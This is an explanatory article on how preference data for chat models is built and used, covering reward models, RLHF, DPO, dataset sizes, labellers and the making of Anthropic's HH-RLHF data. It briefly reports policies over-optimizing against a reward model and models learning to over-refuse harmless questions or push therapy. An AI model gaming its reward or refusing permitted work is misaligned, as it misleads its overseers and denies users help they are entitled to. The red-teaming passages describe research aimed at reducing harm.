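# How the size, dialogue depth and mixture of preference data shape chat models

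## What is preference data, and how does it change a chat model?

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person or an AI judge thought was better. Developers use it to help turn a language model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers people usefully. They first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then train it on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes preference training as mostly a matter of style and of preferences too subtle to quantify. Most new research now goes into a further stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics, but preference training is still a standard step.

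Developers ask for comparisons because people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than an expert can write a good one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

### One comparison

For example, a user might ask how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the loft. Response A explains that the wasps are inside at dusk, that insecticide powder goes on the entrance, and that anyone with an allergy should call a pest controller instead. Response B is an apology and a refusal to help with harming animals. The annotator picks A, so the record contains the prompt, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected.

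A preference record usually doesn't include the annotator's reason for the choice. The annotator may have liked A because it answered the question, because it mentioned allergies, or because it was longer. Training can only separate these explanations through patterns across many thousands of records, and if the chosen responses also tend to be longer, the model learns to favor length too.

Some datasets also record how strong each preference is. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that year, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two model variants, and marked how much better their choice was on a four-step scale that ran down to "negligibly better / unsure". In a longer conversation, the prompt includes everything that came before, so one dialogue can supply several comparisons.

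### From comparisons to a score

The classic method first trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls it a preference model. A reward model is typically a copy of a language model whose final layer outputs a score instead of predicting the next token. Touvron and colleagues started theirs from the chat model because they worried that a mismatch in knowledge between the two models could lead the reward model to favour invented facts.

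A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a single comparison with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, this means minimising the loss

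$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the same $1/(1+e^{-z})$ as above.

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted chance that people prefer the chosen response | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose the untrained reward model scores the refusal about the wasps 1.2 and the real answer 0.2. The gap is −1 and the loss is 1.31, so the update raises the answer's score and lowers the refusal's. The strength of the update equals one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.73 here but only 0.05 when the gap is 3. Comparisons that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it. Most of the training signal comes from comparisons it ranks wrongly, including those where the annotator made a mistake.

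The predictions depend only on the gap between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to every response to the wasp question would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. The size of the gap is informative, at least near the training data. Bai and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with crowdworkers' choices and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

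### From the score to the chat model

Researchers call the chat model in training the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

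Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that copy's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on responses like those in the comparisons, and its scores are unreliable for responses very different from these. A policy trained hard enough will drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, so the score rises while true quality stalls or falls (over-optimization).

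In practice the penalty is small. With $\beta = 0.01$, a response loses 0.1 points of reward if the policy is 22,000 times more likely to write it than the starting model was. Touvron and colleagues used 0.01 for their two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, and found that the penalty helped to stabilise training. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected they could have left the penalty out.

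In the wasps' nest example, the policy writes several answers. The reward model gives higher scores to those resembling response A, so they become more likely and refusals become rarer. The same can happen for questions about ants or mice that no annotator saw, because the reward model scores the answers to those questions too. A preference dataset can therefore change how the model responds to prompts outside it, for better or worse.

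Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use the same score. The policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt, and the developer takes the one the reward model scores highest and either shows it to the user or fine-tunes the policy on it. Suppose the policy refuses the wasp question nine times out of ten. Sixteen samples will still contain at least one real answer about 81% of the time, and that answer will be selected if the reward model scores it highest. Bai and colleagues most often used sixteen samples when they collected data this way. Touvron and colleagues used only rejection sampling for their first few rounds of RLHF, then added PPO on top. They sampled only from their 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on its best responses.

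Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. The RLHF objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant for each prompt. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy, as $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The constant would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between them, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

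$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and every comparison has a loss of 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. (Relative is the important word. The loss also falls if both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster.)

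DPO removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning loop and the need to sample from the policy during training. It keeps the reference model and $\beta$, which still impose the KL constraint implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO in sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

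DPO trains the policy directly on the responses in the dataset, while RLHF uses them only to train a reward model and then trains the policy on its own outputs. The same dataset can therefore have different effects depending on the method, which matters a great deal when choosing data.

### Accuracy, quality and behaviour

A change to the dataset can affect the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons where it scores the chosen response higher. It can also affect the policy's quality, measured by benchmarks or by how often people prefer its answers to another model's, or a specific behaviour, such as how often the policy refuses. Researchers report accuracy most often because it is by far the easiest to measure.

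Later studies suggest that a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to the quality of the chat model trained with it. Touvron and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, other things equal, an improvement in the reward model translates directly into an improvement in the chat model. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models gave better results than the most accurate ones, although its reward models were built on Longformer, a small architecture from 2020. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between reward model accuracy and downstream performance the "proxy gap".

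Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap, because it changes each response's probability according to how far its score is from the average for that prompt. A reward model that gives the wasp answer 0.51 and the refusal 0.49 has ranked them correctly, but the policy will learn almost nothing from those scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the scores of the policy's likely responses vary little, training must be slow, however accurate the reward model is.

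Experiments also tested this, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences. A second reward model ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on this perfectly accurate model improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The second model is an artificial case, and the result is about the speed of improvement. With enough training, a less accurate reward model leads to over-optimization sooner. In the same experiments, an average of accuracy and score variance predicted the gain in true reward better than either alone.

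Rejection sampling uses only the ranking, so accuracy should matter more there, and it does. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on picking the right response out of four. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with downstream performance when each reward model chose the best of sixteen samples. Across 17 PPO training runs, very poor reward models gave worse policies, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark led to about the same result. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy did. For instance, a reward model might start from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from an early version of Tulu 3, although both descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when a reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

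A general benchmark may test a reward model on the wrong prompts and responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the policy's gains much less well than accuracy on the policy's training prompts. *R-Align* (2026), which studied reward models that write out their reasoning before a verdict, reports a correlation of only 0.366 between accuracy on one benchmark and results after RLHF. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation.

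If doubling a dataset adds two points of reward-model accuracy, that is good evidence that the reward model has improved, but only weak evidence that the chat model will improve too.

Both kinds of measurement can miss specific behaviours. Suppose 2% of the held-out comparisons involve a harmless question that sounds dangerous, and the reward model scores the refusal higher in every one of them. This lowers its accuracy by at most two percentage points, yet the policy may learn to refuse such questions nearly always. Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem at an earlier stage of their project, when their policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to training too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Meta's developers noticed by reading the output of one intermediate model that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems, even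 though the series as a whole kept improving.

### Size, depth and mixture

The following sections examine three properties of preference data: size (the number of comparisons), dialogue depth (the number of turns per conversation) and mixture (the proportions of different kinds and sources of data). We learn little about any one property by comparing released models, because their datasets usually differ in all three. Touvron and colleagues list Anthropic's helpfulness data at 122,387 comparisons with an average of 3.0 turns per dialogue, and Meta's own data at 1,418,091 comparisons with 3.9 turns. Meta's set also mixes safety with helpfulness, and its responses are more than twice as long. The chat models built on the two sets also had different base models, annotators and training methods, so if one model does better in long conversations, outsiders can't tell which difference is responsible.

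Size, dialogue depth and mixture are hard to vary independently, even in a careful experiment. A conversation in Anthropic's data typically supplies about four comparisons, so 44,000 comparisons come from roughly 11,000 conversations, whereas 44,000 single-turn comparisons would come from 44,000 conversations. Deepening the dialogues without adding comparisons therefore reduces the variety of conversations. Adding harmlessness data to a fixed amount of helpfulness data changes both the size and the mixture, and keeping the total constant requires removing some helpfulness data.

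## How large are the datasets, and who labelled them?

The preference datasets that developers have publicly described range from about seven thousand to forty million comparisons. Most labels in the largest datasets come from votes on internet forums or from other AI models. Datasets labelled by people hired to choose between responses range from about seven thousand to 1.4 million comparisons.

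Forum votes are the cheapest source. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes 8.3 million training pairs that Anthropic made without hiring labellers. Most came from votes on Reddit and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The rest came from Wikipedia edits that other editors had undone, with the restored version marked as better. Wang, Lin and colleagues later collected about 15 million pairs from StackExchange alone for Alibaba's Qwen team (*WorldPM*, 2025).

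Hiring people costs more, but the developer can choose the prompts and the models. OpenAI hired people for InstructGPT, the instruction-following models that came before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. NVIDIA used about 1,000 annotators for a set of about 10,000 response pairs it published in 2024, which Wang, Dong and colleagues describe in *HelpSteer2*.

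People will also judge answers without pay if the service is useful to them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors put any question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site had collected 243,329 conversations by January 2024, and its operators have since published more sets of votes, including Arena 140K.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled the largest collection. They gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking the labels.

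In the table below, most figures for the early datasets come from Touvron and colleagues, who listed the data behind Llama 2's reward models.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Summarize | 2020 | 176,625 comparisons | Authors of the texts to be summarised | Mostly language models | Hired labellers | Yes |
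| Anthropic's forum and Wikipedia pairs | 2021 | 8.3 million pairs | Site users | Site users | Voters and Wikipedia editors | Source text only |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 2021 | 13,333 comparisons | Mostly Reddit users | A model with web access | Hired labellers | Yes |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 responses ranked for each | OpenAI's customers and labellers | OpenAI's models | About 40 contractors | No |
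| Anthropic Helpful | 2022 | 122,387 comparisons | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | Yes |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2022 | 43,966 comparisons | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | Yes |
| Stanford SHP | 2022 | 385,000 comparisons (74,882 in Llama 2's list) | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit voters | Yes |
| StackExchange, as used for Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,038,480 comparisons | Site users | Site users | Site voters | Yes |
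| Meta's data for Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Annotators | Versions of Llama 2-Chat | Annotators | No |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | 66,497 conversations | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena | 2024 | 243,329 conversations | Visitors | About 50 models | 90,051 visitors | Partly |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 10,681 response pairs | Mostly ChatGPT users | Mostly NVIDIA's models | About 1,000 annotators | Yes |
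| WorldPM | 2025 | About 15 million pairs | StackExchange users | StackExchange users | Site voters | Source text only |
| SynPref-40M (for Skywork-Reward-V2) | 2025 | 40 million pairs, 26 million kept | Existing datasets | Existing datasets, mostly AI-written | The original labellers, then AI models and fewer than 20 people | Sources are public |

Touvron and colleagues also list 33,139 synthetic comparisons. Their eight sources add up to 2,920,903 comparisons, slightly more than the 2,919,326 they report as the total.

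### What counts as one comparison

Two datasets with the same number of comparisons can hold very different amounts of human judgement. InstructGPT's labellers saw between four and nine responses at a time and put them in order. A ranking of $K$ responses settles every pair among them, so it yields

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. That makes 6 for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine. With 33,000 prompts, the total would be 198,000 comparisons if every ranking had four responses and 1,188,000 if every ranking had nine.

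When a labeller ranks nine responses, the ranking yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but the eight between neighbours determine the other 28. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry. A ranking of four responses carries at most 4.6 bits, compared with 6 bits for six independent choices.

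When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine appeared in eight comparisons. They then grouped all the comparisons from each prompt together, which stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out data. Training also took less computation, because the reward model had to process each response only once.

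Conversations inflate counts in a similar way, since comparisons taken from the same conversation share much of their text. The table lists OpenAssistant and Chatbot Arena by number of conversations, so their figures can't be compared directly with Meta's 1.4 million comparisons. Arena visitors can also choose "tie" or "both are bad", so some votes don't record a preference for either response.

Papers can report different sizes for the same dataset. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues' figures for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data add up to 166,353, but Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations. This is probably because Anthropic's files store each comparison as two full transcripts, one ending in the chosen response and one in the rejected response. Half of 338,704 is 169,352, which is within 2% of the Llama 2 total.

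Published StackExchange datasets contain 1.0, 5.8 and 15 million pairs. The site grew between 2021 and 2025, but the number of pairs also depends on how answers are paired. A question with ten answers, all with different scores, has 45 possible pairs, and the dataset's builders decide how many to include.

The size of a carefully labelled dataset understates the work behind it. For HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. NVIDIA added two more annotators if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The final dataset leaves out about half of all the annotations.

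The same project also asked annotators which response they preferred, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) took the three closest judgements for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For instance, the closest three of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so that pair would be dropped. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 comparisons, compared with 10,681 response pairs in the rated version.

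MultiPref, another open dataset, contains 10,461 response pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair, which makes nearly 42,000 judgements. About a quarter of these were ties.

### Votes are weaker evidence than judgements

People who vote on a forum answer may not have read the others. They have no guidelines and may reward a joke, an opinion they share or the first answer that worked. Early comments also have longer to collect votes. Stanford SHP accounts for this by counting a comment as better only if it was posted later and still has the higher score, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). A head start then can't explain the higher score, although other differences in visibility still can.

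The rule for WorldPM was looser. Wang and colleagues took two answers to the same post and marked the one with the higher net vote (upvotes minus downvotes) as chosen. To test whether votes from different sites are equally useful, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and measured how often each reward model picked the right response.

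| Training data | Human votes from Chatbot Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |

With the number of pairs and the base model held constant, StackExchange was clearly the better source. Its users may vote more on whether an answer is correct, but the sites also differ in subject and writing style, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. ArmoRM, a reward model trained partly on GPT-4's judgements, scored 60.2% and 89.8% on the same two tests. Votes from a good forum can therefore compete with purpose-made labels on some tests, at a tiny fraction of the price.

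Votes in Chatbot Arena are closer to a hired labeller's choice, since the visitor writes the question and sees both answers side by side. But the operators set no common standard, because they thought one would be too hard to apply across so many people. They also show some models more often than others, to collect more votes on pairs that are close in quality. This is efficient for ranking models, but it means the comparisons aren't a random sample of what chatbots produce.

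### Whose preferences are they?

The number of labellers has little to do with the size of the dataset. Chiang and colleagues list 143 people for Anthropic's two sets, an average of more than a thousand comparisons each. Chatbot Arena's visitors averaged fewer than three. One prolific Anthropic crowdworker with an unusual preference, such as for answers with bullet points, could affect thousands of records, whereas an Arena visitor with the same preference would have little effect. The Arena's voters aren't representative either, since they are people who chose to try a free website for comparing chatbots.

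Most of the preferences also come from English speakers. English makes up over 96% of InstructGPT's data, over 95% of SynPref-40M and 77% of Chatbot Arena's conversations. NVIDIA removed all non-English prompts from HelpSteer2 because its annotators were all in the United States and it didn't expect them to judge other languages. OpenAssistant covers 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate. Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a deliberate exception. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 66% of the dataset's comparisons are in languages other than English, including Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi.

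Even trained labellers often disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. NVIDIA measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For helpfulness, kappa started at 0.465. Clarifying the guidelines, adding reviews and removing unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706, and dropping the samples with the most disagreement raised it to 0.791.

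The last of these steps, filtering for agreement, is harder to defend than the others because it removes disagreement that comes from people wanting different things as well as disagreement that comes from carelessness. If half the annotators like a blunt answer about a failing business plan and half find it rude, the filter will probably remove the pair, and a reward model trained on the rest learns nothing about the conflict. Meta's researchers instead had at least ten people judge responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so that others can study how preferences vary.

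### From human labels to AI labels

By 2024 many open datasets had replaced human judges with AI models. The widely used UltraFeedback and Nectar, for example, rely on GPT-4. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA accepted that such datasets were more effective for training than the older human-labelled ones, but noted that they pose a legal risk to commercial developers, because companies such as OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. To avoid this risk, NVIDIA removed ChatGPT's replies from the shared conversations that supplied most of its prompts, and had its own model write new replies.

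The human share of preference labels can now be very small. SynPref-40M's annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than 0.5% of the 26 million pairs in the final set. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

Liu and colleagues used these few human labels to help AI models label many more pairs. They trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs that it ranked wrongly, and searched their pool for similar pairs. A group of AI models then labelled the new pairs, guided by up to eight similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. No humans were involved in processing the remaining tens of millions. The researchers kept a pair's existing label if it matched the best reward model's ranking, and otherwise used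 the AI judges. They also checked the labels with a second reward model, trained only on human-verified data.

They also measured how often different kinds of labeller agreed with their human-verified labels. "Objective" pairs have a fairly clear answer, as with a question of fact or a piece of code.

| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
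| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI models with human curation and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The table measures how closely each method reproduces the verified labels, which came from people who had search engines, AI assistants and AI-written guidelines for each pair. AI models with human guidance score higher than people on this measure, but the people without those tools were at a disadvantage, and the AI judges that saw examples of the verified labels had an advantage. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method is better at predicting what users want.

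Training reward models on the labels gives a more direct test. Liu and colleagues began with a reward model trained on their seed data and added pairs that different labellers had filtered. Filtering by AI models alone raised its average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. It would be easy to conclude that human judgement is irreplaceable, but another of their experiments complicates this. They gave the same annotators different amounts of help:

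| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on what to look for | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs each time, and this alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided people may be noise. Most of the benefit came from people who could look things up and run code, so it seems to be due to checking rather than to the labellers being human.

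AI judges have a clear advantage on subjects that human annotators don't know well. Liu and colleagues found them more efficient and reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and code. NVIDIA's annotators had no expertise in programming, so the company filtered out prompts containing code when it built HelpSteer2. For its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA kept human annotation but widened the range of tasks and languages. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the dataset's subjects as general chat, science and technology, code and multilingual prompts, with a majority of human votes deciding each label.

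Some labels need no judge. To make the Code-Preference-Pairs dataset, its developers put bugs into programs and marked the corrected version as better. They also removed comments about the error, so that a reward model couldn't identify the right answer from the comments alone.

Two research datasets from 2026 are much smaller than SynPref-40M and include reasons for their labels. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a pool of about 109,000 existing comparisons, to which a large Qwen model added explanations. The model listed the differences between the two responses, wrote criteria for the prompt without seeing the responses, applied the criteria and gave a verdict. The developers discarded any explanation whose verdict contradicted the existing label. Part of the pool comes from a collection that used human verification, so people still had some influence on the result, but the model wrote the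 reasons.

The training set in *EnGRICH* (2026) has 60,000 comparisons. Of these, 12,000, all from HelpSteer3, include written reasons in the form of critiques derived from human feedback. These reasons could supply information that a bare comparison leaves out, but the other 48,000 comparisons have only a label.

### What the laboratories disclose

Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper was unusually open about its preference data. Touvron and colleagues reported the exact number of comparisons, the average length of prompts and responses, and the proportions in which they mixed their own data with other people's, but they kept the data private.

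For Llama 3 a year later, Meta published percentages instead of a count. General English made up 82% of the comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. Meta had earlier mentioned 10 million samples, but that figure combined preference data with examples for supervised fine-tuning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the coding share amounts to ten thousand comparisons or several hundred thousand.

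Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA complained in 2024 that detailed information about preference data was missing for most leading models, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and open-weight models such as Mistral. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the table above only with data from 2022 or earlier, and Google doesn't appear at all. The table therefore doesn't show how much preference data went into these companies' current models, or how much of it came from people.

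Chinese developers have released some figures. The team behind InternLM2, a 2024 model family, trained its reward models on 2.4 million English and Chinese pairs but did not release the pairs. Alibaba's Qwen team described its 15 million forum pairs in detail in 2025 and reported that pretraining a reward model on them improved results in its internal RLHF pipeline by 4 to 8% on its own tests. After this pretraining, the team fine-tunes the reward model on preference data collected for the purpose.

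## How was Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset made?

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons come from one project, which Bai and colleagues described in 2022. Hired crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at every step. Researchers usually call the dataset HH-RLHF. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an audit of the dataset, reports more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it.

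### One conversation, step by step

A worker on the helpfulness task wrote a message in a chat window, which could be a question, a request to edit some text, or anything else a text-only assistant might help with. The window then showed two responses, from the same model or from two different ones. The worker clicked one of a row of buttons to record which response they preferred and how strongly. The conversation continued from the chosen response, and the worker wrote the next message.

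Anthropic asked workers to pick the more helpful and honest response and gave them examples. In one, the question was how much flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. Anthropic called a response that quoted $317 terrible, because the assistant had no internet access and must have made the price up. A good response said that the assistant couldn't search the internet. The best response also gave a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars.

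Workers clicked near the middle of the row if the responses were about equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues left out the comparisons with the weakest stated preference and gave the rest equal weight, so a slightly better response counts as much in training as a far better one.

Anthropic didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking. The instructions warned that the models often made up websites, but workers still often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

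### Choosing the worse response

On the harmlessness task, workers tried to get the model to do something bad, such as help plan a bank robbery or use offensive language. This is known as red teaming. The window was almost the same, but workers picked the *more* harmful response. Anthropic let them decide what counted as harmful, and at one stage suggested that its regular workers could count confident factual errors as harmful.

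The labels are reversed for training, so the response the worker picked becomes the rejected one and the other becomes the chosen one. The conversation still continues from the worker's pick.

Suppose a worker asks how to get into a neighbour's locked car. Response A refuses and response B suggests a coat hanger. The worker picks B and then asks how to silence the alarm. The first comparison marks A as chosen and B as rejected, but the prompt for the second comparison contains B, followed by the alarm question.

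Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to get better as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. In the harmlessness data, the assistant's earlier replies are the ones that workers judged more harmful, so after the first turn the data has few examples of how to continue a conversation in which the assistant has already handled a dangerous request well.

Bai and colleagues chose this rule so that workers could fully explore how to trick the models. They also noticed that workers who were trying to provoke a harmful response sometimes got confused when asked to pick the least harmful one, and mislabelled responses as a result. But they came to think that their rule made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, partly because it taught models little besides refusing. They recommended that others let workers choose the better response.

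### Three rounds of collection

Anthropic collected the data in three tranches, using better models as the project went on. Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters.

| Tranche | Models that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
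| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a reward model trained on the base data selecting from its responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Helpfulness comparisons make up 73% of the total. The two parts also draw on different mixes of models, with about 95% of the harmlessness comparisons coming from the base tranche, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. If a reward model does better on one part, the reason might be the subject, the choice rule or the quality of the responses.

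Comparisons from the later tranches seem to be harder to judge. Anthropic's final reward model picked the right response in 74% of the held-out base comparisons, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of the online ones. This may be because better models more often produce two good responses that differ only slightly.

In the online tranche, some workers could edit a model's response, and the dataset then recorded the edited version as better than the original. Bai and colleagues say such cases make up less than 10% of the tranche.

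### The workers

Anthropic recruited most of its workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and the rest through Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. It used US workers because spot checks suggested that data from the international workforce was considerably worse.

Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They didn't select workers by how well they chose between responses. They guessed that people who wrote interesting messages would also be better judges, and that a large, varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one.

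The regular group later grew to about 30, roughly half from each platform. Mechanical Turk workers still produced 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, because they took on more work and were paid by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations.

The red teaming involved a larger group of 324 workers, about 50 of whom made roughly 80% of the attacks (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations.

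### How often did people agree?

Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers on only about 63% of them. With so small a sample, the true figure could easily be five percentage points higher or lower. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

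A 63% agreement rate doesn't mean that workers were wrong 37% of the time. That would be true only if the researchers were always right. Suppose instead that each comparison has a better response, and that researchers and workers each pick it with probability $p$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63$$

which gives $p \approx 0.75$. On this assumption, about a quarter of the workers' labels are wrong. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned from the workers' choices. This could happen if training averaged out some of the workers' individual mistakes.

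Researchers usually check labellers by giving them all some of the same comparisons and scoring their choices against answers the researchers have agreed on. This was hard here because each worker was having a different conversation. Anthropic tried asking workers to review one another's conversations, but those who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores. Removing workers with low agreement would therefore have removed some of the people asking the hardest questions.

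### What Anthropic released

Anthropic first published only the helpfulness comparisons and added the harmlessness comparisons later. The same repository also holds 38,961 transcripts from red-team work between November 2021 and June 2022. Ganguli and colleagues document these transcripts separately.

Each transcript is one whole conversation, with the worker's description of the planned attack, a rating from 0 to 4 for how well the attack worked, the model's size and type, an anonymous worker ID, and a harmlessness score from a reward model. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts also has short topic tags. The transcripts don't include the responses workers rejected, so developers can't train a reward model on them in the usual way.

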